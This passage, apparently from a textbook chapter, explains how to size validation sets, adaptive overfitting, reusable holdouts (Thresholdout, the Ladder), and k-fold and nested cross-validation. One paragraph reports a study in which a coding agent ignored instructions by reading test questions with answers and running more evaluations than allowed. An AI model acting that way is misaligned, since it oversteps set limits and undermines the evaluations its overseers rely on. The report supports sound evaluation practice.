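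A team rarely needs that much certainty, since a model half a point less accurate than the best is nearly as good. It is better to size the validation set by how much accuracy the team can expect to gain from using it to choose a model. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of one point, and any two candidates differ on about 10% of examples. The hospital's team has 2,000 held-out records and expects an accuracy near 90%.

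| Validation records | Test records | True gain over an average candidate (points) | Inflation of the winner's validation score (points) | 95% interval of the test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,750 | 1.1 | 2.2 | ±1.4 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 1.3 | 1.3 | ±1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 | ±1.9 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1.6 | 0.5 | ±2.6 |

Even a perfect choice of candidate would gain only 1.9 points. Going from 500 to 1,000 validation records adds 0.2 points of true accuracy and widens the test interval by 0.4 points, while going from 1,000 to 1,500 adds much less accuracy and widens the interval by more. Dividing the held-out records roughly evenly is therefore reasonable here, and Joseph's three-way ratios also make the two held-out sets nearly equal. A team with only three candidates, or whose candidates differ widely in accuracy, could use fewer validation records.

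A team that fixes the model and all its settings in advance does not need a separate validation set, because it has nothing to choose. A team with a few similar candidates can also consider choosing and reporting on the same records. Suppose 20 equally good versions differ on 5% of records. If the team uses all 2,000 records for both purposes, the winner's score is about 0.7 points too high on average and typically 0.9 points from the true score. If the team keeps 1,000 of the records for testing, the score is unbiased but still typically about 0.9 points from the true score, because the test set is half the size. With 1,000 versions instead of 20, the reused score is typically 1.3 points from the true score, and the separate test set is clearly better.

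I would still keep a separate test set whenever someone else will rely on the score, because reusing held-out data biases the score in the model's favor and outsiders can't tell how many versions the team tried. When records are scarce, cross-validation on the training data can replace a fixed validation set.

### When earlier scores shape later models

So far we have assumed that the candidate models were fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, developers look at the scores, change the model and test again. The resulting adaptive overfitting can be much worse than the overfitting from picking the best of a fixed list.

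*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no machine learning. Suppose a leaderboard scores yes-or-no answers on 4,000 examples whose labels are secret and random, so nobody can expect to get more than 50% right on new examples.

1. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers and notes the scores.
2. About half of them score above 50% by luck. On average, these are right about 50.6% of the time.
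3. For each example, the attacker takes the majority answer among the lucky sets and submits the result.

The best of the 1,000 random sets of answers would score about 52.6%. Combining the lucky sets by vote would give about 61%, because each one carries a little information about the hidden labels. On new examples, the combined answers would still be right half the time.

Mania and colleagues explain that when k models are evaluated on the same test set, the worst-case error grows with √(log k) if the models don't depend on the test set, and with √k if a developer can adapt them to earlier scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 models multiplies the error by about 1.4 in the first case and by 10 in the second.

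Honest analysts can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training data. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

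### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out set. The analyst can use the training data freely but gets held-out results only through the program.

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
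3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds random noise to the threshold, which keeps the analyst from working out the exact held-out score by testing models close to it. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the held-out data. When 20 of the measurements carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

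Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the training accuracy has been badly wrong as many times as the budget allows. The held-out set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models tested, so the analyst can test exponentially many models relative to the size of the set.

The constants are very large, though. By the formula in the proof, testing 1,000 models to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, on a budget of ten failures, takes about 17 million held-out records. Collecting 530 fresh records for each model would give the same accuracy and confidence with 530,000 records in total. Dwork and colleagues used much smaller settings in their simulation and say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

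Thresholdout is also less suited to large neural networks that memorize their training data. Such a network scores close to 100% on that data, so for almost every version the gap between the training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold, and the budget would run out. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training set, so a team could compare the holdout score with a validation score instead.

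### The Ladder

Competition organizers have a simpler problem, because they only need an accurate figure for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose. The organizer chooses a step size, such as one percentage point of error, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute its error on the held-out set.
2. If this is lower than the best published error by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step. It becomes the new best.
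3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

If the Ladder publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by at least one percentage point, it can publish at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions it receives. A participant who submits random answers mostly sees the same score, and so learns little about which submissions to combine by majority vote. When Blum and Hardt ran this attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's error estimate became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

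They prove that the published best error is close to the lowest true error among all submissions so far. The gap shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of examples and grows only with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, so submissions need not be limited. As with Thresholdout, the guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, even the best step size guarantees only that the gap is within about ten percentage points.

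Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically, since an organizer can't easily guess a good one. This version publishes a score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition about photo quality, and it produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. A few neighbours in the top ten changed places, but the differences were not statistically significant.

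Later work found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the held-out set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls.

### Reuse has done less harm than feared

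A widely used textbook advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes this advice and notes that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. If the worst-case theory described normal practice, scores on them would have become meaningless long ago.

Kaggle competitions are a good place to check whether repeated use of held-out data leads to overfitting. Participants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the competition, and a private part decides the final ranking. Anyone who overfit to the public part would score lower on the private part. A large 2019 study of such competitions, led by Roelofs, found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to Schneider and colleagues. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise reports that public and private scores generally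 move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

John Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also found no evidence of adaptive overfitting on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark that researchers had reused heavily for more than five years. Miller's team tested for it by repeating the original procedure to make a new test set. The rebuilt ImageNet set is weaker evidence against such overfitting, because the slope between old and new scores is close to 1 after Engstrom and colleagues' correction.

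Similarity between models is part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues prove that if the models a developer might try are similar enough, the number that a test set can evaluate reliably grows roughly with the square of the usual limit, even when the developer adapts to earlier scores. They also cite evidence that having many classes helps. On a test with 1,000 classes, learning that an answer is wrong reveals little about which of the other 999 is right.

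Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. Researchers who care only about whether a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, because they ignore most of the small differences that an attacker would exploit.

### Small test sets and private submissions

These reassuring results come mostly from large test sets and from people who tried models one at a time, but some newer benchmarks are much smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If the systems had all been equally good and any two had got different results on ten tasks, luck alone would have raised the top score by about eight points. The real systems varied widely in quality,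 so the inflation was probably smaller, but nobody could measure it without new tasks.

A leaderboard that allows private submissions has the same problem, even if no one sees the test questions. Suppose a developer privately tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 1,000 questions, where any two versions differ on 10% of the questions, and publishes only the best score. That score will be, on average, about 1.3 points higher than the score of a rival who submits an equally good model once, which is enough to change the order at the top of a close ranking. Readers can't correct for this unless the leaderboard publishes the number of private attempts. The Ladder would help only if the organizer also applied it to the private scores.

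Reporting only clear improvements gives no protection here, because the developer sees every private score and can use them all to design the next version.

### Splitting 100 to 200 tasks

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, can now try many versions of a program automatically. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had such agents improve other AI agents by rewriting their prompts, tools and control code. Each run in the main experiment could evaluate versions of the agent being improved up to eight times. The researchers divided five benchmarks as follows.

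| Benchmark | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (multi-step questions) | 50 | 87 | none |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 98 | none | 100 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 59 | 60 | 486 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 100 | 20 | 115 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 46 | 45 | 80 |

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions in four scientific subjects. Splitting the 98 training questions into 50 and 48 would have left too few in each subject, so Ursekar and colleagues picked the best version by its score on the training questions. They acknowledge and accept the risk of overfitting, which is that they pick a poor version because the optimizing agent has already adapted to those questions. The reported score is sound because it comes from 100 questions that played no part in the choice. But it is imprecise, with an interval of nearly ±10 points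 at 60% accuracy, and the gains on GPQA were five points or less.

VeRO used the same 87 GAIA tasks to choose the best version of an agent and to report its score, because GAIA's official test answers are private. The original agent solved 7% of the tasks. If a run tried eight versions that were no better than the original, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 11% by chance. The VeRO variant that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters scored no higher than this. The strongest variant reached 26%, and selection can't explain a gain of that size.

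The run on MATH shows why a separate test set is useful. The validation score rose from 78% to 92%, but the training score fell and the test score, on 486 problems, did not rise by a matching amount. With 60 validation problems, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 87% has a standard error of 4.3 points. Both validation scores are within about two standard errors of 87%, so they are consistent with no change in accuracy.

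The researchers did not split TerminalBench-2, a coding benchmark with 89 tasks, and used every task for both improvement and scoring. The best run raised the number of tasks solved from 27 to 33, solving 12 new ones but failing 6 that the original agent had solved. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time, and that figure doesn't account for the agent's access to the tasks. The result shows that the agent could fix some failures on those tasks, but it is weak evidence that the new version is better on others.

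Keeping automated developers away from the test set also takes more than instructions. Ursekar and colleagues gave a coding agent the GPQA files and told it not to look at test questions and to run at most eight evaluations on the training set. The agent printed test questions with their answers while checking the data format, and ran nine training evaluations. In VeRO, file permissions prevent the agent from reading the test data, and the software blocks any evaluation beyond the budget.

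## Cross-validation and repeated splits

A team with only 100 labelled records can't spare enough of them for a useful test. If it holds out 20, a single mistake moves the score by five percentage points. Cross-validation avoids this by training several models on different parts of the data, so that each record is used once to test a model that wasn't trained on it.

### How k-fold cross-validation works

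Suppose the hospital wants to predict returns after a rare operation and has 100 patients on file, one record each. With k = 5, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the records and divide them into five groups of 20, called folds.
2. Train a classifier on folds 2 to 5 and test it on fold 1.
3. Start again from scratch for each of the other folds, training on the remaining 80 records and testing on the 20 left out.
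4. Add up the errors. If the five classifiers make 4, 7, 5, 3 and 6 errors, the total is 25 errors on 100 patients, so the cross-validated error rate is 25%.

Five-fold cross-validation on 100 patients uses each patient four times for training and once for testing. If the 100 results were independent, the standard error would be 4.3 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for a single test on 20 patients.

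The score is slightly pessimistic because each classifier learns from 80 patients instead of 100. Using more folds reduces this bias but requires more training runs. The table uses the learning curve from the discussion of split ratios, error = 0.05 + 2/√t, which gives an error rate of 25% for a classifier trained on all 100 patients.

| Folds | Training patients per model | Models to train | Expected cross-validated error |
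|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 27.4% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 26.1% |
| 20 | 95 | 20 | 25.5% |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 100 | 25.1% |

Going from 10 folds to 100 removes one point of bias but requires training ten times as many models, and most people use 5 or 10 folds. In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) cite earlier experiments in which leave-one-out scores also varied more than 10-fold scores.

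The bias can be larger when there are far more features than examples. In one simulation in *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021), with 50 examples and 500 features, models trained on all the data had an average squared error of 2.37. Ten-fold cross-validation estimated it at 2.61, and a single 80:20 split at 3.08.

### What the score estimates

The team normally discards the five classifiers and trains a sixth on all 100 patients. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* gives this as the standard advice and adds that the cross-validated error describes the method of building models, not any specific model.

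Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect 100 patients and train the same kind of classifier. Some happen to get informative patients and end up with an error rate of 22%, others get 28%, and the average is 25%. Each team wants to know its own classifier's error rate, but cross-validation mostly estimates the average, with a small bias because each fold trains on fewer than 100 patients.

Bates and colleagues prove this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. The true error of the trained model depends only on its estimated weights, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the model's fitted values. For a given set of inputs, the weights and the residuals are statistically independent, so a good score doesn't indicate that this team's weights are better than usual. If the team recorded new outcomes for the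 same inputs and cross-validated on those, the new score would be just as informative about the original model.

The same holds for a single split if the team retrains on all the data afterwards. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of model. In simulations with logistic regression and penalized regression, the score did track the error of the team's own model, though weakly. The difference hardly matters when examples greatly outnumber parameters, because all the teams would then end up with nearly the same model. But a regulator who needs a figure for a particular finished classifier should ask for a test on records that weren't used to build it.

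### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

People often compute a standard error from the 100 test results as if they were independent. Bates and colleagues tried this with 90 simulated patients and 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. The problem also occurs in less extreme cases, such as ordinary linear regression on 20 features, where the intervals missed about 15% of the time at 200 examples and coverage stayed poor up to about 400.

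The results are correlated for two reasons. Patients in the same fold face the same classifier, so if it is a bad one, they all suffer. Patients in different folds face classifiers that learned from mostly the same records, and each patient helped to train the classifiers that the other folds tested. With n examples in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validation score is

variance = a₁/n + ((m − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − m)/n) × a₃

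where a₁ is the variance of a single result, a₂ the covariance between two results in the same fold and a₃ the covariance between results in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. Suppose there are 100 patients in ten folds, the error rate is 25%, and any two results have a correlation of just 0.01. The variance is then 1 + 0.09 + 0.90 = 1.99 times the usual figure, and the standard error is 6.1 points instead of 4.3.

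Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) prove in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method of estimating a₂ and a₃ from the results and putting them into the formula is unbiased for every possible population. Let μ be the expected error. A single run lets the team estimate the averages of the squared results (a₁ + μ²), the products of results within a fold (a₂ + μ²) and the products across folds (a₃ + μ²), which gives three equations with four unknowns. Combining these averages with the weights in the variance formula, which add up to 1, gives the variance plus μ², and the team doesn't know μ² exactly. If all the classifiers were unlucky together and made three points more errors than expected, the results would look the same as those from a problem that is three points harder.

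The theorem applies to a single run of cross-validation, so Bates and colleagues use many runs. They leave out one fold, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the fold they left out. The average squared gap includes the sampling error of the left-out fold, which they estimate and subtract to get the typical squared error of cross-validation. In a setting almost identical to the one with 90 patients, the new intervals missed the true error 13% of the time, against 28% for the usual ones, and were about 1.5 times as wide. The method needs about 1,000 times as many training runs, which took ten seconds for that small model.

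On very small datasets, confidence intervals from a single split can be even less reliable than those from cross-validation. On samples of 50 and 100 from two real datasets, the usual cross-validation intervals missed the true value 12% to 24% of the time. Intervals from one 80:20 split missed it 19% to 35% of the time, because each used only 10 or 20 test examples.

### Nested cross-validation

Teams also use cross-validation to choose settings, by scoring each candidate and keeping the best. The chosen candidate's score then overstates its performance on new data, as it does with any held-out set used for selection.

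Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 patients in two equal classes and 6,000 random gene measurements per patient, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They used cross-validation to tune a shrunken-centroids classifier, which assigns each patient to the class with the most similar average profile, and a support vector machine. The selected settings had an average cross-validated error of 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. In 18.5% of the datasets, the shrunken-centroids error was below 30%.

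Nested cross-validation fixes this by treating the choice of settings as part of training. For the hospital's 100 patients and 20 candidate settings, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the other 80 patients, run ordinary 5-fold cross-validation for each of the 20 settings and pick the best.
3. Train a classifier with those settings on all 80 patients and test it on the outer fold.
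4. Repeat for the other four outer folds and combine the 100 test results into one score.
5. To build the classifier for actual use, run the selection in step 2 on all 100 patients, then train on all 100 with the winning settings.

This takes 505 training runs for the score and 101 for the final classifier. Any other step that uses the labels, such as picking the most predictive measurements, has to be repeated inside the loop. The five outer rounds may produce different settings, so the score applies to the whole procedure, including the list of candidates.

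On the data with nothing to learn, nested cross-validation gave shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%. Leaving out one patient at a time is a likelier cause of the excess over 50% than the one Varma and Simon give, which is training on 39 patients instead of 40. The amount of training data can't matter when there is nothing to learn, but removing a patient from two classes of 20 leaves that patient's class one short, and a classifier that leans towards the larger class will then tend to get the patient wrong. Varma and Simon's explanation fits better in a test with ten informative genes, where nested cross-validation gave the support vector machine an error of 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

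A later simulation study, *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance*, also found that tuning and scoring on the same folds overstated performance, especially with weak signals or few patients. Adding an outer 5-fold loop brought the score closer to that on an external test set.

Leaving out more data in each round can't reliably replace the outer loop. Smaller training sets raise the estimated error while model selection lowers it, and *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* describes simulations in which the two biases cancelled at some intermediate size. But that size depends on the data, the method and the number of models tried, so a team can't know it in advance.

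### How much the shuffle matters

Cross-validation starts with a random shuffle, and a different shuffle gives a different score. Krstajic and colleagues repeated nested 10-fold cross-validation 50 times on 79 chemical compounds, predicting which ones cross from the blood into the brain. The error rate ranged between about 13% and 23% across the repeats, or 10 to 18 misclassified compounds.

The range of 13% to 23% reflects only the variation between random shuffles of the data, so it doesn't support the team's conclusion that the chosen model's error on a large sample could lie anywhere within it. Averaging more repeats can make that variation as small as the team likes, but the team will still have only 79 compounds. At an error rate of 17%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 25%, and the correlation between results would make it wider.

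The chosen settings also varied. One method for predicting how toxic 322 compounds are to aquatic life requires choosing how many combined variables to use. Across fifty shuffles, the chosen number ranged from 10 to 15, and the most common, 13, was chosen 23 times. For predicting the melting points of 4,126 compounds, the number ranged from 34 to 60. Krstajic and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the settings with the lowest average error over many repeats. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repeats as the generally accepted number.

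Rankings can be unreliable when two methods have similar scores. On both the toxicity and the melting-point data, ridge regression did slightly better on average than its competitor, but the ranges of their scores over 50 shuffles were almost identical. A team that shuffled once for each method could easily have found the opposite order. Using the same folds for both methods makes the comparison fairer, for the same reason that pairing helps on an ordinary test set.

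### A theorem for averages over many splits

Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for scores averaged over several splits. For large datasets, the difference between the average score and its target follows a normal distribution. Its variance is the usual variance for n independent test examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the procedure. The factor is (1/π + M − 1)/M for M random splits that each test on a share π of the data, and 1 for k-fold cross-validation.

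| Procedure | Variance factor | Interval width compared with 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One split, testing on 20% | 5 | 2.2 times |
| 10 random splits, testing on 20% each | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| 100 random splits, testing on 20% each | 1.04 | 1.02 times |
| 5-fold cross-validation, once or repeated | 1 | 1 |

The theorem places only weak conditions on the model. The trained model must converge to some limit as the data grow, but the limit can be wrong and convergence can be slow. Earlier theorems needed stronger conditions, which are hard to check for random forests or neural networks. This theorem also requires the number of folds to stay fixed as the data grow, which excludes leave-one-out cross-validation.

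This does not contradict the finding that the usual intervals are too narrow, because Fava's interval is for a different quantity, the average true performance of the models trained on the folds. If those models all happen to be poor, their true performance is low as well as their score, so the low score is not an error. The theorem is also a large-sample result, so it gives little assurance for 90 patients with 1,000 features.

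With enough data, the hospital's team could therefore claim that its five classifiers have an average error rate of 25% on new patients from the same population, plus or minus 8.5 points. The interval doesn't strictly apply to the classifier retrained on all the data, which should usually be a little better. A team that wants to use the models it tested can keep all five and average their predictions. Fava writes that for yes-or-no outcomes the squared error of this combined model equals the average of the separate models' errors, but it is usually lower. If two models give a patient who returns a 20% and a 60% chance of returning, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the combined prediction of 40% has an error of 0.36. The interval therefore tends to overstate the combined model's error.

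The normal interval can fail when an analyst compares two models that perform about equally well. As the data grow, the models make nearly the same predictions and most of the noise in the comparison cancels out, so the formula no longer describes the small differences that remain. Fava first tests whether any of the trained models beats the baseline, accounting for the dependence between splits, and extends the interval to include zero if the test detects no advantage. The result can still overstate a very small real advantage, so Fava also offers a more cautious version.

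Fava applies the method to 319 households in Accra, Ghana, using survey data from 2009–2010 to predict which would be below the poverty line 13 years later. Fava trains random forests with three folds and 200 repeats per run, and combines many such runs into the final estimates. In the third of households with the lowest predicted risk, 4.6% were poor, compared with 12.2% in the highest third. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 15.0 percentage points. An older method that takes the median over splits gave −5.2 to 20.8 points, so the difference is significant only under the new method. However, only 22 of the households were poor, about five of them in the lowest third, so a large-sample theorem is a weak basis for an interval that only just excludes zero.

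Fava provides a formula for how much a p-value might rise if another researcher used the same data with different random splits. If that rise could push the p-value above the significance threshold, the analyst should run more repeats. Fava advises using few folds and as many repeats as is convenient, with at least one repeat for every ten examples.

### When cross-validation doesn't help

Cross-validation multiplies the computation needed for training. Krstajic and colleagues used 50 repeats of 10 folds in both the inner and outer loops, or 250,000 rounds of training and testing for each method, with up to 100 settings per round. That is feasible for ridge regression on a few thousand compounds. Nobody would train a large language model ten times to get a better estimate of its accuracy, and its developers rarely need to, because they have plenty of data for a separate test set. Cross-validation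 is harder to plan when labels are few and training takes a lot of computation, since a team may have the resources for only a single 5-fold run.

More folds and repeats can't correct a pool that misrepresents its population. For the hospital in the young town, averaging over 1,000 shuffles would give a very stable estimate of 90%, still five points above the true accuracy. More folds and repeats can't correct wrong labels either, because the errors end up in every fold.

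As with a single split, all of a patient's scans must stay in the same fold. If the data are ordered in time, the test data in every round must come from later dates than the training data.

Cross-validation also sets no records aside for a final test. If the team looks at the score, adds a new measurement, reruns the procedure and keeps whatever helped, it is adapting to all 100 patients. Even the nested score then becomes too optimistic, because the team made those decisions outside the loop. The team can check for this only with patients who arrive after it has stopped making changes.
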